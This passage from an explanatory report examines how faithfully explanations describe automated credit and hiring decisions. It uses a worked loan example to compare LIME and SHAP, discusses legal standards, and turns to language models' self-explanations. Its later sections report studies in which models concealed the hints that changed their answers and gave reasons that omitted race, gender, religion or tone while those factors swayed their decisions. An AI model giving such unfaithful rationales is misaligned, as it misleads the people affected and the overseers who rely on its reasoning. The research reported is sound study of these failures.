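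An explanation that matches a model's results may still be wrong about how the model produced them. Many post-hoc methods build a simpler stand-in for the model, and researchers check how often the two agree. Rudin points out that a stand-in can agree almost always and still use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so race could help to predict the scores even if COMPAS never used it. The explanation "You were rated high risk because you are black" could therefore fit the scores but misdescribe how COMPAS calculated them.

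An explanation can be faithful without being informative. "Your score was 60" is true to Ana's formula, but it only repeats the result. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use this kind of empty explanation in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* to distinguish faithfulness from informativeness.

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should be faithful to. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness by the model's behaviour on a particular input, while Jacovi and Goldberg define it by the model's reasoning process. The difference matters for the two versions of Ana's program, which reach the same scores by different steps, because no test of behaviour can distinguish them. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that many tests rely on the assumption that models with the same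 predictions reason in the same way. Most research on post-hoc methods deals with behaviour, which is easier to observe.

### How LIME and SHAP work

The two best-known post-hoc methods both produce feature attributions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the person's record.
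2. Run each copy through the model and note the score.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to these scores.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the real model's score for the copy z, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g short. For Ana's formula, LIME can recover the weights 2, 5 and −10, because a weighted sum fits the formula perfectly. For a more complicated model, LIME's answer depends on how the user defines "close" and on which random copies the computer draws. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

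Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the gap between the person's score and a baseline, such as the average applicant's score. Starting from the baseline, SHAP switches one feature after another to the person's own value and records how the score changes. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders. The attribution for feature i is

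φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and n is the number of features. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the person's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For a weighted sum, the order doesn't matter, and each attribution is the weight times the applicant's difference from the average. Ana gets 2 × (40 − 45) = −10 for income, 5 × (2 − 5) = −15 for savings and −10 × (3 − 1) = −20 for credit applications. These add up to −45, which is her 60 points minus the average applicant's 105. The three attributions are also the shortfalls an American lender would find by comparing her with all applicants.

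Lundberg and Lee prove that only one attribution of this additive kind meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's actual score, an absent feature must get zero, and a feature's number must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The proof assumes some way of representing an absent feature, which users have to choose.

### A formula with an exception

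Suppose the lender changes one rule, so that savings count only for people with at most 2 applications. Ana has made 3, so her score is now 80 + 0 − 30 = 50. The average applicant still scores 105, which leaves a gap of 55 points. SHAP divides this gap using the scores of all the mixtures of Ana and the average applicant.

| Savings | Credit applications | Score with the average income (45) | Score with Ana's income (40) |
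|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (average) | 1 (average) | 105 | 95 |
| 2 (Ana's) | 1 (average) | 90 | 80 |
| 5 (average) | 3 (Ana's) | 60 | 50 |
| 2 (Ana's) | 3 (Ana's) | 60 | 50 |

Switching to Ana's income lowers the score by 10 points in every row, so income gets −10. Switching to her savings lowers it by 15 points if the number of applications is still 1, and doesn't change it if the number is already 3. Savings come before applications in half of the orders, so savings get the average, −7.5. Switching to her applications lowers the score by 45 points if savings are still 5, because the 25 points for savings disappear as well, and by 30 points if savings are already 2. Applications get the average, −37.5. The three numbers add up to −55, the total change in the score.

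If Ana reads that her savings took 7.5 points off her score, she may well start saving. That would not help, because with three applications her score stays at 50 however much she saves. She would get the loan with an income of 65, or with savings of 8 and one fewer application.

SHAP's arithmetic is correct. It divides the 55-point difference between Ana's score and the average applicant's among the formula's inputs, averaging over every order in which one applicant's values can be switched to the other's. But Ana wanted to know what would happen to her score if she saved more, and SHAP's numbers don't show that. They also don't show the exception, which is what she most needs to know about the new formula.

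The attributions also depend on how absent features are treated. The calculation above fills them in with the average applicant's values, which Lundberg and Lee describe as a simplification for models that are close to a weighted sum. Another option is to average the scores of real applicants. Suppose they all have an income of 45 and savings of 5, but four fifths have made no applications and one fifth have made five. The average number of applications is still 1, but the average score is 100 instead of 105, and Ana's attributions become −10, −6 and −34.

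LIME has a similar weakness. It correctly gives savings no weight if the user treats only records with three or more applications as close to Ana's, but it gives savings a positive weight if the user also includes records with two.

### Methods that disagree

Other methods give different numbers. The *gradient* measures how fast the score changes when a feature increases slightly. *Gradient times input* multiplies that rate by the person's value for the feature. A lender could also compare Ana's points on each feature with the average applicant's, as the American commentary allows for points scores. The four methods give the following results for the formula with the exception.

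| Method | Income | Savings | Credit applications | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | −10 | Effect of a slight increase |
| Gradient times input | 80 | 0 | −30 | Points for Ana's own values |
| Comparison of points | −10 | −25 | −20 | Ana's points minus the average applicant's |
| SHAP | −10 | −7.5 | −37.5 | Share of the gap, averaged over all orders |

Income, savings and applications each come first in at least one row. Every number is correct for what it measures, so disagreement between the methods does not alone prove that any of them is unfaithful. But "the main reason" is meaningless to someone who doesn't know which method the lender used.

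Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found the same thing in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model. On data about 4,937 defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement tended to be stronger on German credit data, which has more features, and was at least as strong for a neural network as for a simple logistic model.

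In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed people who work with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the methods agree more. This would make choosing easier, but two methods can agree on an answer that misleads the applicant. Any method that starts from the same average applicant and switches in Ana's features in every order will also give her savings −7.5.

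Tests of faithfulness also give conflicting results. Two common tests are *sufficiency*, which measures how close the score stays to the original when the model gets only the features an explanation names, and *comprehensiveness*, which measures how far the score moves when the model loses those features. Suppose the lender wants to give just one reason for Ana's score of 50 and is choosing between savings and income. An average applicant with Ana's savings scores 90, which is closer to 50 than the 95 scored by one with her income, so savings do better on sufficiency. Ana's score would stay at 50 if she had average savings but rise to 60 if she had an average income, so income does better on comprehensiveness.

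Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three widely used measures. They conclude that the general demand for faithfulness doesn't settle what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test that claim, or how to combine the results. A developer has to justify these choices by the purpose of the explanation. They also examined a procedure, based on a version of Shapley values, that an American bank had proposed for picking the reasons in its refusal letters, and found that the setting justified only some of the procedure's choices.

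### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Rudin makes a more radical criticism, arguing that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, whatever method or test is used. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be an equivalent model that people can read, and the lender could use it instead of the original. An explanation that matches the model for 90 per cent of applicants is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, accept part of this. They write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and they aim only for one that is faithful near the person's record.

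Rudin's argument works against stand-ins meant to replace the model for all applicants, but not against narrower statements. "With an income of 65 you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the formula with the exception. It could be just as true of 1,650 trees, and the lender could check by running the altered record through them. The sentence is far shorter than the model because it covers only one altered record. An explanation can avoid being wrong by claiming very little, but it may then tell Ana nothing she can use.

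### What an attribution cannot reveal

Ana would like to infer from her attribution whether saving more would help. Consider a second lender with this formula:

Score = 21.25 + 2 × income + 2.5 × savings − 18.75 × credit applications

Ana scores 50 with this lender too, and the average applicant scores 105. SHAP again gives −10, −7.5 and −37.5. But here each additional thousand euros of savings adds 2.5 points, and savings of €22,000 would get her the loan. She can't tell from her score and the three SHAP values which lender she is dealing with.

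Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The method is *complete*, which means that the attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average score in the baseline.
- The method is *linear*, which means that if the model merely adds up separate functions of the features, each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.
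- The feature can take a range of values around the person's own, and the baseline includes values outside the range the person is asking about.
- The lender's model could be any of a rich set, in which every kind of behaviour near the person's record can go together with many kinds of behaviour further away.

SHAP meets the conditions on the method, and moderately large neural networks meet the condition on the model. Under these conditions, a model whose score rises with savings near the person's record can produce the same attribution as one whose score falls with savings. The same holds for any two ways the score might behave there. A person who sees only the attribution therefore can't reliably tell which kind of model produced it. In the worst case, the chance of recognising one kind plus the chance of recognising the other is at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

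A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better, but they often failed. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

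Some ways of learning how a model behaves remain reliable despite the theorem. If the model is a weighted sum and the recipient knows this, all these methods show its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for very small changes. Anyone who can run the model can also skip the attribution and test the model directly. Ana's lender could enter savings of 3, 10 and 50 into her record and see that her score stays the same. Subtler questions take more runs. In one example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 runs to detect a small effect with more than 90 per cent reliability, and they had to assume a limit on how fast the output can change.

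*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions fail even on very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features. It proposes giving such a group a single number. For Ana, the lender could report that savings and applications together lowered her score by 45 points, which is true whether the lender switches income before or after those two features. The combined number still hides the exception, but it no longer implies that savings matter by themselves.

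### When an explanation rules nothing out

Bilodeau and colleagues deal with one family of attributions, while Günther and colleagues consider local explanations in general. Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model might do for other people. They start with all the models the recipient considers possible and keep those that give the recipient's actual result. They then drop any that would not give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step rules out some pattern of predictions for a random sample of other people.

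| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a known maximum slope | the slope is limited and can change only at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| Rule that covers similar records (an *anchor*) | a tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the rule has no exceptions, or the tree has limited depth |
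| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | no closer record would change the result, or the tree has limited depth |

The negative results hold even if the lender is honest and the computer calculates everything exactly. The proof for SHAP uses the fact that Ana's attributions depend only on the overall average score and the scores of records that share at least one value with hers. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of the other applicants in a sample and give each of them any score without changing Ana's attributions. More explanations don't help, since the result holds for any finite number of them.

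A faithful explanation can be incomplete even when the model is readable. If a model adds up one curve for each feature, SHAP gives exactly how much each of the person's values contributes compared with the average. But that is only one point on each curve, so it doesn't show how the contribution would change if the value were higher or lower. A lender with such a model should print the full curves instead.

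Real trees always have some depth limit, but the positive results are useful only if that limit is low enough and the recipient knows it. Pratama and Tseng's deepest collection can put a record through 4,000 tests, so it is equivalent to a single tree of up to that depth. For a tree of depth K, the proof uses samples of more than 2 to the power of K people, which at a depth of 4,000 is a number with over 1,200 digits.

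The definition is strict because it covers only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Lenders have little reason to build a model with a tiny box around each applicant, and a SHAP value may be decent evidence about the models they do build. Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to future work and say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. Without further facts about the model, though, Ana has no guarantee that she can learn anything from her explanation about what would happen if her record changed.

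### Stating the limits and testing the method

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from results like these that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. They argue that an explanation shorter than the model has to leave something out, so critics will always find a case in which it fails, and proving this for one method after another achieves little. A method might be faithful enough for one kind of model but not another, or for some applicants but not others.

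A lender could then tell applicants how far to trust their explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well LIME's weighted sum matches the model on the altered copies and showing the user the result. Explanation cards state the range of records for which a counterfactual's advice holds. An estimate from a sample can miss a rare exception, so it is weaker than a guarantee. For Ana, a statement such as "no amount of savings up to 50 would have changed your score" is more useful than either method's report, and the lender can check it directly.

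Researchers can also test a method on a model whose workings they know, and the formula with the exception is a small example. If SHAP suggests that Ana's savings matter when they don't, users learn not to read its numbers as advice. A good result is harder to interpret, because a method that passes on simple models may still fail on an opaque one with an exception that nobody thought to test. Krishna and colleagues note that the true importance of each feature is usually unknown when people need post-hoc explanations.

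Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to models that their makers describe as interpretable. Researchers once treated the "attention" weights in language models, which show how strongly a model draws on each word, as explanations in themselves, but later studies cast doubt on this. Ana's original formula passes easily because the explanation is the calculation itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the rule Rudin would draw from this, that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without first proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. This rule would probably exclude almost all black boxes from such decisions.

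### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

European law doesn't go that far, so decision-makers need to know which post-hoc methods might satisfy it. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) compared ten in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They read Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, as requiring explanations that are faithful, stable and short. SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, followed by anchors at 0.68 and a method that combines SHAP with rules at 0.67. LIME scored 2 out of 5 on each aspect of faithfulness and 1 out of 5 for stability, because it relies on randomly altered copies of the input and its answers can vary as a result.

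SHAP received full marks for naming only features that influence the result. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which it did little better than guessing and LIME sometimes beat it. One reason is that ChatGPT drafted the marks and Sovrano and colleagues then revised every one using published studies, so the marks are not measurements. They also say that a high score does not prove compliance.

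The other reason is that the two papers define faithfulness differently. SHAP divides the gap between Ana and the average applicant exactly, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if she changed something. A decision-maker that chose SHAP because of its faithfulness score could still send her advice that doesn't work.

### Whether the law demands faithfulness

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in CK's case that a decision-maker must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. To that extent, European law requires faithfulness in a sense close to Jacovi and Goldberg's, because the explanation must describe what the decision-maker did. An explanation that is merely convincing would not meet this requirement, and neither would one based on a stand-in model that reaches the same result from different features.

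An explanation does not have to be complete, since the Court rejected complex formulas and thought that a statement of how the model would behave with different data might be enough. The most natural reading is that whatever the explanation does contain must be true of the model that made the decision. Researchers' measures of faithfulness can contradict each other, so they can't be used to settle how close an approximation has to be.

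On this reading, a list of SHAP values alone is a doubtful answer to Ana. A separate method produced those values after the lender refused her, by comparing her with the average applicant and taking the features in every possible order. That comparison was not how the lender reached its decision. "We ignore savings if you have made more than two applications" would be a short, true description of part of the lender's procedure. Shanklin and colleagues argue that American rules on refusal letters, and the purposes of those rules, also call for faithful reasons.

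A lender whose model has 1,650 trees may be unable to offer such a sentence. It can still run altered versions of Ana's record through the real model and report the results, which requires no approximation. Ana would have to trust the lender's report because she can't run the model herself, a difficulty the Viennese court also raised in CK's case. An expert with access to the model could repeat the lender's runs in a few minutes.

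## When a language model states its own reasons

A lender that doesn't want to run hundreds of altered records can have a language model write Ana's explanation instead. The language model can assess her application and state its reasons, or it can turn the feature attributions of another model, which made the decision, into a letter. An employer could do the same for job applicants, and a public agency for people claiming benefits.

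Companies have gone furthest with language models in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, name the AI recruitment start-ups Mercor and Paradox, worth 2 billion and 1.5 billion dollars. They report that LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, use similar systems. According to Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, many organisations screen résumés with general-purpose language models without adapting them to the task. The European Central Bank's workshops showed that banks have been slower, though researchers have built and tested such systems on loan records.

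### Turning another model's numbers into a letter

Writing the letter seems to be the safer job for a language model, because the reasons already exist and it only has to put them into words. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, gave three language models ranked lists of the features behind 500 loan predictions and asked for the rankings back. The researchers found one mistake in 3,000 runs, where a feature about late payments in the past two years came back as "Past 2 Months". But the models returned only feature names in order, not sentences, and did not have to state whether a feature had helped or hurt the applicant.

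Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the four strongest factors behind a prediction, each marked as raising or lowering the risk, and asked it to explain them in sentences. In one rationale they checked, the model's text reversed the direction of three of the four. One case doesn't establish a failure rate, and the model was tiny by current standards. Still, their remedy of checking each finished text against the attributions, instead of trusting the instructions, is sensible for any model. A letter that told Ana her three credit applications had counted in her favour would fail that check.

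Geng and colleagues also tested the language models without giving them the attribution ranking. The models were given an applicant's 24 features, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had defaulted, and had to name the four main reasons, about as many as an American refusal letter gives. On average, they named fewer than one of the four features that the attributions ranked highest. Picking four features at random would match about 0.7. With two worked examples, the best language model matched about two of the four for a simple logistic model and about one and a half for boosted trees. Stronger language models exist now, but they still have no access to the credit model's weights and can only guess from general knowledge what lenders care about.

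### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

When the language model makes the decision itself, the order of the text matters, because each word depends on everything before it. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. If the model gives its verdict first, the justification that follows is a post-hoc explanation, which can't have influenced the verdict but may still be right.

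Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be unfaithful too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this happens. The prompt may already have settled the answer, so that the reasoning only rationalises it. The model may need the extra computation that writing more text provides, even though the text doesn't describe that computation. Or the choice of words may encode information that readers can't see.

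### Experiments with planted hints

Nobody can check a model's written reasoning directly against the billions of numbers in the model. Researchers therefore add a cue to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added cues such as a suggested answer to prompts. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

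Those models had not been trained to reason at length. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested two models that had been, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is honest.

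Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7 per cent of these its reasoning acknowledged the hint. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also varied with the kind of hint.

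| Hint | Changed answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its result in Anthropic's test. Young's explanations are that the new hints were blunter, that the standard for what counted as acknowledging a hint was looser, and that the model may have changed between the tests. Classifying the same answers by a second method raised the overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. An employer therefore could not quote any of these percentages as the reliability of its screening model.

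Another of Young's results is more worrying for someone who has been refused. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the private reasoning referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suspects that the models suppress the information. But the prompts asked only for a choice between four options, which gave little occasion to discuss hints in a short final answer. Either way, an applicant is likely to receive only the final answer, because developers have commercial reasons to withhold the raw reasoning.

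Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Davies and Bearman reviewed what three developers had disclosed by October 2026. Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its recent models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and that GPT-6 Astra could do many more tasks without written reasoning. The developers measure faithfulness in different ways, so their results can't be compared directly.

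### Asking a model what would have changed its decision

A quiz question with a hint is very different from a loan application. A closer test is to ask a model for a counterfactual, meaning a change to the case that would have altered its decision, and then check whether the decision changes when the case does. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that language models sometimes failed to produce a counterfactual, and that when they did, their prediction for the altered case often contradicted it.

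Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, could also measure how far each suggested change was from the smallest one that would have worked, because their tasks had only two to four features. One task was to predict from age and education whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. They asked seven models for a prediction on every possible combination of feature values (1,920 in the income task), which showed exactly where each model's answer flipped. Then they asked for counterfactuals, meaning changes to the input that would flip the prediction, and tested each in a new conversation.

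When the models were asked for any change that would flip the prediction, they nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To get a house over a price of 1.5 million dollars, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data in 46 per cent of cases. When the models were asked for the smallest change, they tended to propose one too small to flip the prediction. In the income task, the share of proposed changes that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. Random variation in the models' answers explains little of this failure. In a check on one model, 91 per cent of the changes that failed still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

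If a language model had refused Ana using the lender's formula, the first kind of answer would be "savings of 50", which is true but needlessly discouraging. The second would be something like "savings of 6", which sounds helpful but would leave her at 80 points. The lender could catch both faults by running the altered application through the model before sending the letter.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often propose edits that change their decisions. When the prompt included a rationale to guide the models, their edits were smaller and closer to what people consider relevant, but changed the decision less often. A lender that revises its prompt until the letters read well may be making them less accurate.

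Comparisons with SHAP are harder to interpret. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), language models classified loans and bankruptcies, and their own accounts of how features affected the result agreed with SHAP values only slightly more than half the time. SHAP can also be a poor guide to how changing a feature would affect the result, so some of the disagreement may come from SHAP.

### Race and gender in résumé screening

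Karvonen and Marks compared language models' decisions about job applicants with the reasons the models wrote, and examined the internal workings of some of the models. They took about 110 real résumés from information technology workers and changed only the names and pronouns, so that each résumé appeared to come from a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination.

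With a bare prompt, the warnings seemed to work, and interview rates hardly differed by race or gender. Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include: the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages on diversity from the company description. Asking the model to reason before giving its verdict removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the researchers told the model to be more selective.

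Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for any mention of race or gender, first by keyword and then with another language model, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason at length and favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points in one scenario. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name and pronoun changed, but neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning.

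In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé. Both explanations cited about twenty years of experience, an engineering degree, a government or military background and a résumé that needed polish. The explanation for Williams was that the strengths outweighed the format, while the one for Baker gave the format and background as grounds for rejection. Each explanation is plausible by itself and accurate about the résumé. But both cite the same facts, so under Lipton's difference condition those facts can't explain why only one candidate got an interview.

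The researchers then changed the internal activity of four models with public weights. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they averaged each model's activity for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and treated the difference as the direction in which the model represents race. They did the same for gender. While a model assessed the résumés, they moved its activity along these directions to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The edit also reduced gaps when the only sign of race was a college affiliation, such as the historically Black Morehouse College.

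This is good evidence that the representations of race and gender helped cause the different decisions. However, the written reasons came from different models, which were commercial and whose internals the researchers could not edit. The study also used broad company descriptions instead of detailed job descriptions, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025.

A careful employer might test for the effects of race and gender anyway, because they are obvious factors. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically searches for less obvious ones. A language model proposes factors that might matter, and the system writes two versions of each application that differ in one of them. The system reports a factor if it shifts decisions significantly but is cited in the tested model's stated reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases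 where the decision changed.

Among 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed when the affiliation did. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured applications in a formal tone by 3 to 4 points. If such a model refused Ana because she wrote informally, she would probably read that her savings were too low. But shifts of this size change the result for few applicants, and the stated reasons may be adequate for many of the others.

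### When written reasons are informative

Karvonen and Marks suspect that written reasoning is especially unreliable in résumé screening, because a model can reach a verdict without working anything out and can easily find plausible grounds for it. On harder tasks the model may need the written steps. Arcuschin and colleagues cite an argument of this kind by Scott Emmons and others for monitoring models by reading their reasoning, but add that even necessary steps may omit something that influenced the answer. A model assessing a benefit claim, for example, might have to add up a year of irregular wages in writing, which would reveal a mistake in the sum but not a reluctance to believe certain claimants. As models learn to do more without writing, fewer tasks require the written steps that expose such mistakes.

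The best evidence in favour of written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observer, another language model, sees the original case and the answer, and predicts the answer for a real record that differs in one or two features. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

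(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of an observer's errors that the explanations remove, so explanations that raised the observer's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would score 0.33. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including predictions of income and of which employees would leave, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations scored slightly higher than those that other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests they contain some information about the model that an outsider could not have guessed.

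Some explanations were much worse than the average. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its stated principle was not to intervene actively. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. An applicant receives only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

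People also misreport their reasons. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, and none of them gave its position as the reason. Karvonen and Marks took their method from studies of human employers, in which researchers sent out matching résumés under different names. A recruiter who favours some names is unlikely to write that in a rejection letter. This partly supports the critics of a double standard. But an employer can run one résumé through a model a thousand times under different names, which it can't do with a recruiter, so it has less excuse for passing on a model's false reason.

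### Whether such a text meets the legal standards

European law requires an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Reasoning that a model writes before its answer covers the procedure at best, although a company could argue that it literally meets the whole requirement because the text was a step in producing the decision. If a minority religion or a formal tone changed the result and the text doesn't mention it, the text leaves out a principle that the model applied, and the applicant can't learn from it which of their data mattered. A justification written after the decision has a weaker claim to meeting the requirement, because it wasn't part of the procedure. In either case, the company needs evidence from outside the text that the stated reasons are true.

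American credit law requires lenders to state the factors they actually considered or scored, but it accepts these statements from loan officers, who may be mistaken about their own motives. A lender might ask for the same tolerance for a language model. The comparison is weak where the lender could easily have tested the stated reason. If raising the applicant's savings never changes the model's decision, "insufficient savings" is hard to defend as a principal reason, even if it reads naturally. A lender that uses the language model only to word a letter has the simpler task of checking the wording against the attributions, but it remains responsible for the attributions.

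Checking a text against the application is not enough. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems, treats accurate written assessments by a model as a separate legal requirement wherever applicants may be owed an explanation. It tests whether the assessments are consistent with the résumé, but acknowledges that this does not establish what happened inside the model. The texts about Williams and Baker would probably both pass this test.

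A lender can avoid most of these problems by using the language model only to read Ana's bank statements and fill in her income, savings and credit applications. The formula would then make the decision, and the lender would know exactly why it refused her. If the model misread her savings as 2 instead of 10, the wrong figure would be in her record, where she could find it.

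## Whether decision-makers can manipulate explanations

The organisation that explains a refusal also has the most to lose if the refusal was wrong. If Ana finds a mistake, her lender may have to reverse its decision, and if she finds discrimination, she may sue. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting *adversarial* when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. It contrasts this with cooperative settings, such as engineers looking for faults in their own company's model. The engineers all want the most revealing explanation, so having several to choose from helps them.

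The lender's interests partly align with Ana's, because it loses a good customer if it refuses her by mistake. But it will probably never find out about that mistake, whereas it would certainly notice a lawsuit.

### The argument against post-hoc explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations of complex models cannot achieve the law's aims in adversarial settings. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

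1. An explanation helps people trust a decision, contest it or do better next time only if it is correct.
2. A decision-maker that expects a challenge has no incentive to reveal how its model really works. It would rather give an explanation that nobody can dispute.
3. A complex model has no single true reason for a result, so nobody can refute an explanation by comparing it with the right one.
4. The decision-maker controls most of what shapes the explanation: the method, its settings, the model itself and the group of people with whom the method compares the applicant.
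5. It can therefore pick a plausible explanation that suits it, and an outsider cannot show that it should have picked another.

Their experiments mostly support the fourth step. With a common type of model trained on German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On medical data, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP's explanations of the same prediction could differ considerably between them. A lender with two equally accurate models could choose the one whose explanations are less awkward.

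The second step is weaker when the parties will deal with each other for years. Bordt and colleagues themselves say that this gives people a reason to be honest, because a lie could make others trust them less later. A credit bureau scores the same people for decades, but its customers are the companies that buy the scores, so losing the public's trust would hurt it less.

Some explanations can still be refuted despite the third step. Under the formula with the exception, savings count only for people with at most two credit applications. If the lender told Ana that savings of 10 would have got her the loan, anyone who could run the model would see that this was false. Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner who can run the model no longer needs the explanation and should test the model directly. That is good advice for a regulator looking for discrimination, but Ana would still need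 someone to tell her why the lender refused her.

### Choosing, inventing and engineering explanations

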